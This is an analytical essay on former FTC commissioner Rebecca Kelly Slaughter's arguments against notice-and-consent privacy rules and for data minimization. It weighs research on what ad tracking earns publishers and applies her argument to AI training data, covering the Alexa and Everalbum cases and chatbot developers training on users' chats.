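# Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on data minimization and surveillance advertising

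## Why Slaughter says notice and consent does not protect people

Rebecca Kelly Slaughter is an American lawyer who sat on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from May 2018 to March 2025. Before that she worked for Senator Charles Schumer, becoming his chief counsel in 2014. She led the FTC as acting chair from January to June 2021, according to her questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee. President Trump removed her, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in June 2026, as ABC News reported in *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026).

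At the FTC, Slaughter argued against notice and consent (lawyers also call it notice and choice), which lets a company collect data if it discloses what it does and the user agrees. She wanted the law to limit the collection itself, an approach called data minimization. Her main target was surveillance advertising, which uses profiles of people's tracked behavior to aim ads at individuals. The industry prefers to call it targeted or personalized advertising.

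### How the FTC came to enforce privacy policies

When Slaughter took office, the United States had no general privacy law for businesses. Separate statutes cover video records, cable records and some health data. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, Solove and Hartzog (2014) noted that no federal law directly protected the data that merchants such as Amazon collect, and that none focused on much of the data collection by Facebook and Google.

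In the late 1990s the FTC feared that legislation would stifle a young internet, so it encouraged companies to post privacy policies voluntarily. McDonald and Cranor explain in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, a 2008 study from Carnegie Mellon University, that no company had to publish a policy, but the FTC could hold companies to the policies they did publish. A 1998 survey for the agency found that 92% of US commercial websites collected data, but only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. A majority of the commissioners later asked for an online privacy law, according to FTC testimony to Congress, but Congress did not pass one.

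That left Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority* (2022) sets out the two tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to influence the consumer's choice. A practice can count as unfair only if it meets three conditions:

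- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC can charge a company with deception when it breaks a promise, but an unfairness charge can cover more. McDonald and Cranor give the example of Cartmanager, a maker of shopping-cart software that secretly rented out customer lists. It had no privacy policy of its own to break, so the FTC argued unfairness instead. Solove and Hartzog think cases like this had added up to substantive standards that went well beyond making companies keep their promises, even though nearly all of the cases settled and judges ruled on hardly any. Slaughter agrees that the agency had begun to move beyond enforcing promises. But the remedy in an ordinary deception case is to tell the truth, and a company that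 discloses heavy tracking somewhere in its policy has already done so.

### From "privacy" to "data abuses"

Slaughter criticized notice and consent in *The Near Future of U.S. Privacy Law* (2019), a speech at the University of Colorado Law School that September. By October 2021 she had turned the argument into a list of five assumptions that she considered false: that privacy is the key issue, that transparency is the key solution, that the only policy options are opt-in and opt-out, that free services need surveillance advertising, and that the FTC is powerless without new legislation. She presented the list twice in three weeks, first to an advertising-industry audience in *Disputing the Dogmas of Surveillance Advertising* (2021) and then to the International Association of Privacy Professionals in *Wait But Why?* (2021). The two keynotes share long passages. Her position had hardened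 since 2019, when she took consumers' reasonable expectations as her guide but still allowed that plain-English notice and true consent "can play a valuable role" in some places, a concession that neither 2021 keynote repeats.

Slaughter's objection to the word "privacy" goes back to the 2019 speech and a story about her family. Her seven-year-old son liked jigsaw puzzles, but his younger siblings ruined them, so she looked for a puzzle app and chose a free one with ads over a paid one. Soon after, her husband overheard the boy's device playing aggressive propaganda about the perils of women working outside the home. The boy was watching short videos to earn virtual coins for more puzzles. His parents deleted the app and bought the ad-free one.

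Nobody in this story leaked a secret about the child, and a consent form would not have helped him. Slaughter therefore uses "data abuses" to mean all the harms that come from collecting and using data, which include discrimination, manipulation, weaker competition and the surveillance of workers as well as lost privacy. The label matters to her because people who define the problem as sharing information without knowledge or consent will look for solutions in more knowledge and more consent.

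Slaughter tells the story as a case of targeting, but nothing in it suggests that the boy was shown that video because of a profile of him. An advertiser who bought space in free puzzle apps could have reached him too. The story better supports her other point, that her family could pay to escape and others cannot. Her broad label also risks grouping harms that have different causes. She says that all these harms "stem from the same indiscriminate data collection", which fits discriminatory ad targeting well. It fits less well with Facebook's internal finding that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls, because the pictures may matter there as much as the data.

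### Five reasons to distrust consent

In all three speeches Slaughter cites an estimate that a consumer would need 76 work days a year to read every privacy policy she encounters. The number comes from a 2012 article by Alexis Madrigal in The Atlantic, which Time's *You'd Need 76 Work Days to Read All Your Privacy Policies* repeated, and Madrigal was writing about McDonald and Cranor's study. Their own figure is much lower. They took the policies of 75 popular websites, found a median length of 2,514 words, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which makes ten minutes per policy. They then estimated that an American internet user visits 1,462 different sites a year:

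1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours, or about 30 eight-hour days.

Seventy-six eight-hour days come to 608 hours, or 25 minutes per policy. The 76-day figure looks like a mistake, because the article also gives the study's national total as 53.8 billion hours, which is roughly 243 hours for each of the 221 million Americans then online. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported the result as about 250 hours, or 30 working days.

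Even the 244 hours is a rough estimate. McDonald and Cranor had no annual data on site visits, so they scaled up monthly figures from the ratings company Nielsen and assumed that people read each policy once, word for word. The total fell to 154 hours when they timed people who only had to skim a policy for one basic fact. But legal jargon slows readers down, and anyone who compared rival sites, as the FTC's theory expects, might need twice as long. Policies also seem to take longer to read now. *Americans would waste a whole workweek every month* (2023), by Nord Security, which sells privacy software, puts the reading time for the 96 sites an American visits in a month at 46.6 hours, or 29 minutes per policy. With McDonald and Cranor's allowance for repeat visits, that would be around 50 working days a year.

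The correction does little to weaken Slaughter's argument, because nobody will spend 30 days reading privacy policies either. She made a better argument at a 2019 Brookings public discussion, *The Role of the Federal Trade Commission in Privacy and Beyond*. She said she tries to read the policies and is better equipped to understand them than almost anyone, but often cannot work out what a company is doing with her data.

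Even a user who understands the terms cannot negotiate them. As Slaughter put it at Brookings, nobody can accept paragraphs one through eight and send back edits to paragraph nine. This alone does not show that users are unprotected, since shoppers do not negotiate over toothpaste either, and competition often protects them anyway. Her argument depends on her further claim that many services have no real competitor, which is truer in some markets than in others. The puzzle app had a substitute, and McDonald and Cranor observe that a reader can buy the same book from several shops with different policies, but that Wikipedia has no direct substitute.

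Companies also design consent requests to get the answer they want. Slaughter points to "dark patterns", interface tricks that lead people to do what they otherwise would not, and concludes that an apparent choice may result from manipulation. She is right that a click obtained this way is weak evidence of what the user wants. But regulators could ban these tricks and still rely on consent.

Better consent forms would do less to fix the remaining problems Slaughter raises. Much of the tracking is done by companies that the user never chose to deal with. They follow people across devices and locations, then share or sell what they learn. At Brookings, Slaughter gave the example of Facebook, which collected data about people who had never signed up for it. People cannot consent to terms they have never been shown, and listing every later recipient would only make a notice longer.

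Even if notice and choice were meaningful, Slaughter argues, they would still put the whole burden of protection on users, who have very little control over their data once a company has it. The company knows what it collects and can stop. This is her deepest objection because it applies even when a policy is well drafted and the company acts in good faith. It also matters legally, because injury counts as unfair under Section 5 only if consumers cannot reasonably avoid it. A company can always reply that the user could have read the policy and said no. If Slaughter is right about consent, that reply fails, and the FTC can challenge practices that a company has honestly disclosed. She still has to show substantial injury that outweighs the benefits.

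### What the FTC found at six internet providers

The day before her second keynote, the FTC published a staff study that Slaughter could draw on. In 2019 the agency had ordered six internet service providers, among them AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and T-Mobile, to answer questions about their data practices. Together the six held about 98% of the mobile internet market. According to the FTC's announcement, which followed a 4–0 vote, several of them combined data across product lines, used browsing and app data to target ads, sorted customers into sensitive categories such as race and sexual orientation, and shared real-time location data with third parties. Several promised not to sell personal data but let others use and profit from it, and hid the disclosure in fine print. The choices they offered were "often illusory", according to the FTC's summary for businesses.

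Slaughter cited the study's customer segments, with labels such as "viewership-gay", "Gospel and Grits" and "last income decile", to argue that the harm goes beyond privacy, because an advertiser can use them to include or exclude people by group. She also cited the fine print to argue against notice, but the study supports that argument less than she suggests. A company that promises not to sell data and then lets others profit from it already has a problem under the old deception test, so no new theory is needed. She gets stronger support from the finding that providers combined browsing data, television viewing and even the contents of email for purposes unrelated to internet service. The staff thought this would likely surprise customers, though that was their judgment and not a survey result. Internet providers are also an extreme case, because many of them can see all of a customer's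 unencrypted traffic.

### The case for asking people

A serious argument for consent is that people want different things. Slaughter admits to liking a swimsuit ad that kept appearing in her social media. A good consent request lets each person decide, which a rule against data collection does not. Christine Wilson, a Republican commissioner who shared the stage with Slaughter at Brookings, said that consumers can make informed decisions about which services to use once they have the information, and she wanted legislation to provide it. But she credited Slaughter with the point that consumers cannot make every decision themselves, and agreed that notice and choice is useful only in "pretty limited applications".

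Some evidence suggests that clear notices change behavior. McDonald and Cranor cite an experiment with Privacy Finder, a search engine that used icons to show how well each site's policy matched the user's preferences. Participants paid more to buy from sites with better ratings. But McDonald and Cranor also note that most users remained unfamiliar with P3P, a standard built into popular browsers that lets software read privacy policies on the user's behalf. People can act on good information when they see it at the right moment, but the companies that write the notices have little reason to present it that way.

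After the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect in 2018, websites began asking visitors for consent more often, and Slaughter said in 2019 that people "became numb to the questions". She offered no data, but most people who have used European websites will probably believe her. This numbness is a reason not to ask on every page, but a much weaker argument against asking once and clearly.

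Apple did roughly that in 2021, when it began to require iPhone apps to show a short, standard prompt before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. A user who refused could keep using the app. In both of her 2021 keynotes, Slaughter said that consumers given the choice decline tracking in numbers that are "sending shockwaves" through the industry, though she gave no rate in either. She uses the refusals as evidence of what people want, which makes sense only if the choice was real. This is awkward for her because elsewhere in the same speeches she calls choice "illusory at best".

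The two claims are compatible if the stronger one is weakened somewhat. Apple's prompt avoided most of the defects she lists. It was short, refusing did not lock the user out, and the company that wanted the data did not control the basic question. Apple could do this because it has power over every app on its phones, but Slaughter does not want privacy to depend on one or two such companies, which can cut off everyone else's data while still collecting their own. A regulator could make a similar prompt a legal requirement and apply it to Apple too. That would address much of her complaint about consent as companies practice it, and it would respect the choice of the minority who say yes.

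A better consent prompt would not answer the complaint about data abuses. If a lender or an employer uses profiles to shut out a group, or a campaign uses them to spread falsehoods, it harms people who refused tracking as well as people who accepted it, so one person's consent cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Slaughter never puts it quite this way, but this is her best reason for limiting collection even where the prompt is good. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that the harm to others is real and that the collection causes it.

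## What data minimization would require, and whether free services could do without surveillance advertising

In *Wait But Why?*, Slaughter proposes a data minimization rule under which companies should collect "only the information necessary" to provide the product or service a person requests, and should use it only for that. She would also strictly limit how companies share and store the data and how long they keep it. She is "extremely skeptical" of secondary use, meaning use for any purpose other than the one the data was collected for. A food delivery app, for example, needs its customers' addresses. It could use them to deliver food but could not sell them.

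### Where the rule comes from

Slaughter traces minimization to the Fair Information Practice Principles, a set of 1970s norms for handling personal records. COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, already contains a minimization provision, as does the GDPR, which limits personal data to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Her version is stricter than the GDPR's, under which the company specifies those purposes and can include advertising if it has legal grounds. Slaughter measures necessity against the product the customer asked for, and customers rarely ask to be profiled.

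Slaughter's least comfortable precedent is national security surveillance, which she worked on in the Senate when Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection program. Intelligence agencies must meet a standard such as "reasonable articulable suspicion" before they collect certain data, and must promptly destroy records that contain no relevant intelligence. She admits that minimization has not achieved what it promised there, and suggests calling it "purpose and use limitations" to avoid the bad associations. She concludes that collectors of information hold enormous power and will almost inevitably abuse it without oversight. But if written limits fell short at a few agencies with their own overseers, the FTC would struggle to police them across millions of apps and websites. Her argument is stronger when she points out that governments cannot acquire data that nobody collected.

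She also promises "bright-line" rules, which is optimistic. A video service needs a viewing history to recommend what to watch next. A company that wants more data can redesign its product to need more, or describe personalized ads as part of the service. Someone would have to decide what the customer really requested, and Slaughter does not explain how.

### The flashlight app

Some cases are easy, and Slaughter's favorite is "Brightest Flashlight Free", an Android app that switched a phone's camera flash on and off. It also sent users' locations to advertising networks. The FTC charged the developer, who settled in 2013, with failing to disclose this.

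Under a disclosure rule, the flashlight app's developer could have kept collecting users' locations by adding a sentence to the terms of service, and Slaughter sees no reason to think that most users would have noticed. A minimization rule would have prohibited the collection, even if users had agreed to it, because a flashlight works the same way everywhere. The developer would then have needed another way to make money.

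### From less data to no targeting

Slaughter expects data minimization to "effectively disable" surveillance advertising without banning it. She argues that if companies cannot collect data indiscriminately, ad networks cannot build profiles for targeting individuals, and that once nobody can make money from profiles, the incentive to over-collect "falls away".

This works best for ad networks, which know people only through data from other companies' sites and apps. A social network needs much of its data to run the service, so a limit on collection would still leave Facebook with a record of what each user posts, likes and watches. Only the limit on use would keep that record out of its ad system. Slaughter also overstates the effect on incentives, because companies want data for other reasons, such as setting prices and training algorithms. And a company that depends on targeted ads will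 not care much whether the law bans them or makes them unworkable, so she has to defend her rule as if it were a ban.

Slaughter argues that advertising can pay for free services without profiling users, as it did for radio, television and newspapers. Those media relied on people's attention, while surveillance advertising also takes their data. She would keep contextual advertising, which matches an ad to the content beside it, such as running shoes next to an article about marathons. She would also allow targeting by "broad and general categories".

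Contextual advertising can pay very well when the content reveals what someone wants to buy. For example, advertisers don't need a profile of a person who searches for flights to Rome. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that Google did not use behavioral targeting for its search ads for years. It also cites a 2008 estimate that behavioral targeting brought in only 3.4% of online advertising income, so the free web once operated largely without it. But advertisers can infer little about what someone wants to buy from a war report, and almost nothing from a flashlight app.

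### The case for targeted ads

The advertising industry argues that everyone gains from targeting. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti (2026) set out this argument in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* before criticizing it. In the industry's account, consumers get free services and more relevant ads, merchants pay to reach only likely customers, publishers earn money from their content, and intermediaries earn a share by making the market more efficient. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, has emphasized the benefit to publishers. Its report *The Socio Economic Impact of Internet Tracking* (2020) devotes a chapter to the revenue that the open web would lose without tracking data.

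The industry's defenders also worry about small firms, which, unlike national brands, cannot afford to show ads to many people who will never buy. *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing*, a review of the research, concludes that privacy measures favor large incumbents, which have less need for other companies' data and can afford the compliance costs. Slaughter's rule would address part of this concern, because it would also restrict what the large platforms do with their own data, but it would not lower compliance costs for small firms.

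Moradi and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew survey in which 71% of Americans said they benefited very little or not at all from companies' data collection. But people may underrate the benefit of free websites, so the survey is better evidence of resentment than of how much people benefit.

Slaughter's opponents have a fair complaint that the name "surveillance advertising" prejudges the practice. Slaughter herself spoke of "behavioral advertising" in 2019, and economists on both sides of the dispute use that term too. Her later term does make clear, as "personalized" does not, that these ads depend on tracking people. But the choice of term doesn't show how much harm the tracking does or how much money it brings in.

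### What tracking is worth

Most of the research concerns cookies, small files that let a website or an ad exchange recognize a returning browser. A third-party cookie belongs to a company other than the site the person is visiting, and lets that company follow the person from site to site.

Slaughter relies on a finding that a cookie raises a publisher's revenue by only about 4%. The finding comes from *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* (2019), by Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, who studied a week of ad auctions in May 2016 on 60 websites owned by one large media company. Ads cost an average of $1.18 per thousand when the browser had a cookie and $0.74 when it didn't, a difference of almost 60%. But the two groups also differed in browser, device and country, which all affect the price.

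To compare similar visitors, Marotta and her co-authors estimated each visitor's probability *p* of having a cookie. They weighted ads with a cookie by 1/*p* and ads without one by 1/(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, an ad without a cookie counts ten times, because only one in ten similar visitors would lack a cookie. They also adjusted for features of the ad, the website and the advertiser, and most of the difference disappeared.

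The size of the remaining premium for ads with cookies depends on how prices are averaged. In dollars, the study's adjusted estimates are $1.02 per thousand ads with a cookie and $0.93 without, a premium of about 9%. The 4% figure comes from a version of the model that uses logarithms, which gives less weight to the most expensive ads. A publisher pays its staff out of total revenue, so 9% may be the more useful number. Slaughter also presents the study as "good news for smaller publishers", although the data came from a company whose fashion sites alone had drawn about 37 million visitors by that point in the year.

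Her other example is the New York Times. According to news reports she cites, the paper stopped selling ads through open exchanges on its European pages after the GDPR, then stopped behavioral targeting there too, and its ad revenue did not drop. She concedes that nobody can generalize from one of the world's most famous publications. Another reason not to generalize is that cheaper sites lose business when tracking ends. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* explains that tracking lets an advertiser identify Times readers by a cookie and reach them later on a cheaper site, instead of having to buy space from the Times.

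Google's researchers got a very different result from Marotta's. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, Ravichandran and Korula (2019) describe an experiment that switched off personalized data for a small random share of users over 96 days. Among the 500 publishers that earned the most through Google's ad system, average revenue from those users fell by 52%, and news publishers lost 62%. A 52% loss means that a cookie more than doubles revenue, whereas Marotta and her co-authors found that it adds 4%. Google profits from tracking, so it had an interest in the result. But it assigned users at random, which avoids the main weakness of Marotta's study, and it tested far more publishers.

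Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, also found a 52% loss, using a different method. They compared similar ads shown to people who had and had not opted out of targeting through the industry's AdChoices program. People who had opted out accounted for only 0.23% of American ad impressions, so they were an unusual group. The loss was about $8.58 per person, shared by publishers and the ad exchange.

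Both studies were public by October 2021, when Slaughter told the privacy professionals that she had "yet to see evidence" that microtargeting brings substantial value to advertisers or publishers. She had been more careful in 2019, when she cited the 4% figure but granted that other studies suggested "a much stronger value" and said there was not enough information to be sure. The evidence for that stronger value had grown by 2021, and she gave no reason for dismissing it.

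Newer experiments point to a revenue loss of about a third. The UK's competition authority oversaw a test in which Google randomly assigned Chrome users to keep third-party cookies, lose them, or have them replaced by Privacy Sandbox, Google's set of more private substitutes. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025), in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, analyzed more than 200 million ad impressions from the test, across over 5,000 publishers, and found that revenue fell by 29% without cookies. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* puts the loss in the published version at about 35%, and at 66% in the European Union. Privacy Sandbox recovered only about 4% of the loss. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation helped fund the research, but the regulator's own figure was similar. PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results* reports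 it as around 30% per impression, even with the substitutes in place. Two months earlier, Google had abandoned its plan to phase out third-party cookies.

Detailed profiles may not earn most of this money. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2022), in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, found that a user's browsing history itself adds little value. Cookies have other uses too, for example limiting how often a person sees the same ad and recording whether a sale followed. In Google's 2019 experiment, people without personalized data clicked 29% more often to complain that they had seen an ad multiple times. A law could perhaps allow some of these uses and still forbid profiles. Slaughter does not discuss this option, which might preserve much of the revenue with less harm to privacy.

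Advertisers gain from tracking too. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They estimated that if Meta could no longer target ads with data from other companies' sites and apps, the median cost of winning a new customer would rise 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93, and small advertisers would suffer disproportionately. One of the four authors works at Meta, but the study is the best support for the industry's claim about small firms. Slaughter's rule would probably cost these advertisers even more, because it would also stop Meta from targeting ads with data from its own apps.

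### If nobody could track

Slaughter questions all these numbers because she doubts that anyone can measure the value of tracking while only some advertisers use it. She argues that if no advertiser could track, they would all compete "on a level contextual playing field".

A made-up example shows why she may be right. Suppose a publisher sells 1,000 ad slots at $1 each, and then cookies are removed from 100 of them. Advertisers now pay $0.50 for each of those 100 and spend the $50 they save on the other 900, which raises the price of those slots to about $1.06. An experiment would show that untracked users bring in 53% less than tracked users, yet the publisher still takes in $1,000. If cookies were removed from all 1,000 slots, advertisers could not move their money to tracked users, and the publisher might lose nothing.

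Something like this happened after Apple blocked third-party cookies in all iPhone browsers in September 2020. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers' Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) compared what American websites earned per ad from iPhone and Android users. For the average site, iPhone revenue per ad fell by only 1.2%, and by mid-2021 the two kinds of phone were roughly level again. Revenue per ad from desktop users, most of whom advertisers could still track, rose by 3.7%, which suggests that some advertising money moved to desktop. But large sites lost more than the average site, and the data did not cover total revenue. Kircher and colleagues also think iPhone revenue recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. Slaughter's rule would forbid those too, so revenue might not recover in the same way under it.

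Her objection also calls into question an assumption behind some of the other estimates. *Economic Impact of Opt in versus Opt out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* reports that Apple's 2021 tracking prompt cut the trackable share of ad traffic from its American users from 73% to 18%. It estimates that this reduced ad revenue from Apple users by 21%, on the basis that trackable ads sold for 51% more. If that price gap depends on how many other people advertisers can still track, the 21% figure could be far off.

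The 4% figure comes from the same kind of market. About 91% of the ads in that study had a cookie, so the price of the ads without one depended on everyone else's tracking, just as it did in Google's experiment. Slaughter therefore cannot use the objection against the large estimates and still rely on the small one. The objection also doesn't guarantee that a universal rule would be cheap. My example assumed that advertisers would spend the same amount, but they may spend less if each new customer costs more. Ravichandran and Korula raise this possibility but did not measure it.

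Bans that cover a whole category of content come closer to what she proposes, and their results are less favorable to her case. In 2019 Google banned targeted ads in Android games for children. Kircher and Foerderer (2024), in *Ban Targeted Advertising?*, found that developers, especially young firms that depended on ads, abandoned many of the games, although games of exceptional quality improved. Platform Papers' *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising* reports that the number of new games fell by 36.3%. In January 2020, after a settlement with the FTC, YouTube limited personalization on all videos made for children. *COPPAcalypse?*, a study of 5,066 leading American channels, found that creators of children's videos then produced 18% less content and their channels lost 20% of their views.

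Neither case is a perfect test, because YouTube also switched off subscriber notifications and playlists for these videos, which probably reduced views, and developers could shift their efforts to games the ban did not cover. But children's content ought to suit contextual advertising, since it is easy to guess what to advertise beside a video about toys. The result also complicates Slaughter's complaint that only some families can pay to escape apps like her son's free puzzle game, because if free games disappear, families who cannot pay will have fewer games.

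Privacy rules seem to have done less harm to the wider web. Moradi and colleagues argue that the studies behind the industry's case tend to measure short-term losses to particular groups, and that online services have adapted to existing rules and continued to thrive. Kircher and colleagues cite research finding that the GDPR had little effect on the amount or quality of website content, but they note that many sites did not comply with it. There are few researchers on either side of this debate. Acquisti co-wrote the 4% study, the iPhone study and the article with Moradi, and Johnson worked on both the AdChoices and the Chrome studies, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

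Slaughter says fairness may justify limits on targeting even if they reduce revenue. She argues that a benefit to one group does not excuse harm to another when a less harmful method could deliver much of the same value. This is a better argument than her claim that the evidence is missing. But she describes the cost as "marginal reductions in revenue", and losing a third of ad revenue is not marginal for a site that depends on it. The larger the loss, the more harm the FTC would have to prove to call targeting unfair under Section 5.

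## How the argument extends to training data for algorithms

The argument's link to training data, the examples a machine-learning system learns from, comes from *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, a paper Slaughter published in August 2021 with two members of her staff, Kopec and Batal. She cites it in a footnote to her keynote to the privacy professionals, but the keynote does not discuss training data. Most of the paper concerns discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and health care, but Slaughter also describes how algorithms sustain what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism", a business model that turns people's attention and data into money.

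### The loop between algorithms and data

Slaughter writes that algorithms both fuel surveillance capitalism and are fueled by it. Spelled out, the loop has four steps:

1. A platform's algorithms choose the videos or posts most likely to hold a user's attention.
2. The more engaged she is, the more data she generates.
3. The platform uses the data to adjust its algorithms, often in real time, and they get better at capturing attention and making money from it.
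4. Better-targeted ads bring in more revenue, which pays for more collection.

The first three steps are Slaughter's, but the fourth is partly an inference. She says companies exploit engagement "to fuel not only advertising revenue but also further data collection", so engagement produces both money and data. She does not say that the revenue pays for the data collection, though it probably does. She also never says that limits on collection would weaken the incentive to gather training data. That inference also relies on the keynote's claim that companies will stop over-collecting once they cannot make money from profiles.

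The loop works only if targeting pays well. In the August paper, Slaughter explains that YouTube and its video makers have a strong incentive to mislabel children's videos because behavioral advertising "is more lucrative than contextual advertising". This conflicts with what she said in October, when she doubted that targeting was worth much. If targeting adds little revenue, ending it would do little to reduce the incentive to collect data, so her argument about algorithms depends on the August claim.

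### Alexa and the children's recordings

In 2023 the FTC and the Department of Justice charged Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. According to the FTC, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and even then failed to delete the transcripts from all its databases. The recordings were valuable for training Alexa to understand children, whose speech differs from adults'. Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty. Newsday (2023) reported that the company denied breaking the law.

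The Department of Justice noted that COPPA lets a company keep a child's recordings only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected them. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that companies may not keep children's data forever for any reason, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya made the same point in a statement that Slaughter joined. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, quotes its line that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law". No such retention limit protected adults, and the charges about their recordings relied on Amazon's failure to honor deletion requests.

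Slaughter gave a simpler account of the case in April 2026 testimony to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026). She said that Amazon collected the children's voice data "in order to train AI models", specifically for voice recognition. This goes further than the charges, which mainly concerned how long Amazon kept the recordings and whether it deleted them. Improving speech recognition was only one of three reasons Amazon gave for keeping them, along with responding to voice commands and letting parents review what their children had said.

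Alexa cannot answer a child without recording the question, so a limit on collection alone would have changed little. Slaughter's rule would have had to rely on limits on use and retention. The case also counts against her claim about incentives, because the FTC's account of why Amazon valued the recordings doesn't involve advertising. Amazon would have wanted a better voice assistant even without targeted advertising. Data minimization could still have stopped Amazon from training on the recordings by forbidding that use, but it would not have removed the motive.

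### Deleting the algorithm as well as the data

A fine may not deter a company that keeps what it built. If a model made from wrongly kept recordings is worth $100 million, a company that pays a $25 million fine and keeps the model still profits. Algorithmic disgorgement, in which the FTC orders the company to delete the models or algorithms as well as the data, is meant to prevent this.

Slaughter's main example is Everalbum, a company that stored users' photos. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had broken its promises about when it would use facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos it had wrongly obtained, along with any facial recognition models developed from its users' images. The FTC's authority to require this comes from its power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. Slaughter wrote that companies should learn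 from the remedy that collecting data illicitly to train AI is "not worth it".

The Alexa settlement was weaker. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) prohibits Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve any "data product", which includes models. But it lets Amazon keep using products it made before the deletion, so Amazon could keep what Alexa had already learned from the recordings.

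Even full deletion can come too late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without the users' knowledge. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026 without a fine. The settlement forbids them to misrepresent how they handle personal data, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, then deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). By then it had held the photos for twelve years, and the deletion did not take away anything it had earned from the models.

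Disgorgement also applies only if the company has done something illegal, and openly training on users' data may be legal unless a minimization rule forbids it. The two remedies work well together because the rule establishes in advance what data companies may not use, and disgorgement takes away the benefit if they use it anyway.

### When a fair algorithm needs more data

Slaughter's paper also gives reasons to collect data, and these are hard to reconcile with a strict version of her rule. She attributes bias in some algorithms to training data that reflect human prejudice or do not represent everyone. Amazon, for example, tried to build a hiring algorithm from past résumés, most of which came from men, and abandoned it because it discriminated against women. Similarly, a voice assistant such as Alexa will probably understand children badly if it is trained only on adults' speech, so a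 ban on training with children's recordings protects their privacy but may give them a worse product.

Another million résumés from the same applicant pool would not have fixed Amazon's hiring tool, because they would have had the same skew. Developers need data from the right people, and indiscriminate collection is a poor way to get it. Amazon could recruit families for a speech study, tell them what it was for and pay them. Slaughter's rule could permit this if it treated the study as what the families had signed up for. However, volunteers may differ from other families, and the study would cost Amazon more than keeping recordings it already had.

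Testing an algorithm for bias creates a harder conflict with data minimization. Slaughter and colleagues describe a widely used health care algorithm meant to find patients who needed extra care. It used past spending as a measure of need, but white patients spend more than equally sick Black patients. This cut the number of Black patients it flagged by more than half. Researchers discovered the problem by comparing about 40,000 white and 6,000 Black patients at one hospital, then worked with the manufacturer to reduce the bias by 84%. They needed to know the patients' race to do this.

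LinkedIn's search engine answered some searches for women's names by suggesting similar men's names. The company had not tracked gender, and an executive later conceded that this left it unable to check whether the results were biased.

US rules require mortgage lenders to collect demographic data but generally prohibit other lenders from doing so. The rules make an exception for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. Slaughter urges lenders to use it, but few do, and she suspects they fear that the data will support claims against them. Many of the lenders that do test estimate a borrower's race from surname and address instead of collecting it.

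A borrower's race is not necessary to provide a loan, so the rule in Slaughter's keynote, read literally, would forbid a lender to ask for it. She does not mention this conflict in the speech. It looks fixable, because she already insists on a strict limit on use, with lenders using the data only for testing and never for marketing. But she also needs an explicit exception to the limit on collection, and each exception would make her "bright-line" rule a little less clear. Other companies would soon ask for exceptions for security, fraud prevention and research, some with good reason.

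### Chatbots and "product improvement"

Slaughter wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed, and companies have since found a much larger use for what their customers type. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to train on children's chats. The practice continues, and *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains how to opt out for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI.

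King and colleagues think the shortage of new text gives developers a reason to collect as much data as possible from their own customers, which may lead them to undermine data minimization. This is better evidence than the Alexa case that demand for data would continue if targeted ads ended.

Slaughter's rule would forbid training a chatbot on users' questions, if the need for the data is judged one user at a time. A chatbot needs a user's question to answer it but does not need to train on it afterward, so training is a secondary use. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, Google does not train on the prompts of paying users and OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default, yet those customers still get answers.

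Companies can reply that a chatbot works only because it learned from people's data. No single conversation is necessary, but if every user's data is off limits, the product may stop improving for all of them. The same reasoning applies to a spelling corrector that learns from the corrections its users reject, which the strict rule would treat as an abuse though few people would call it one. A more workable rule might let a company use data to improve the service the person asked for, but for nothing else. Google and Meta, which disclose that they may use data from their other products to train or personalize chatbots, would then have to stop doing so. But "improvement" is vague, and a company that trains one general model for all its products could claim that data from any product improves all of them.

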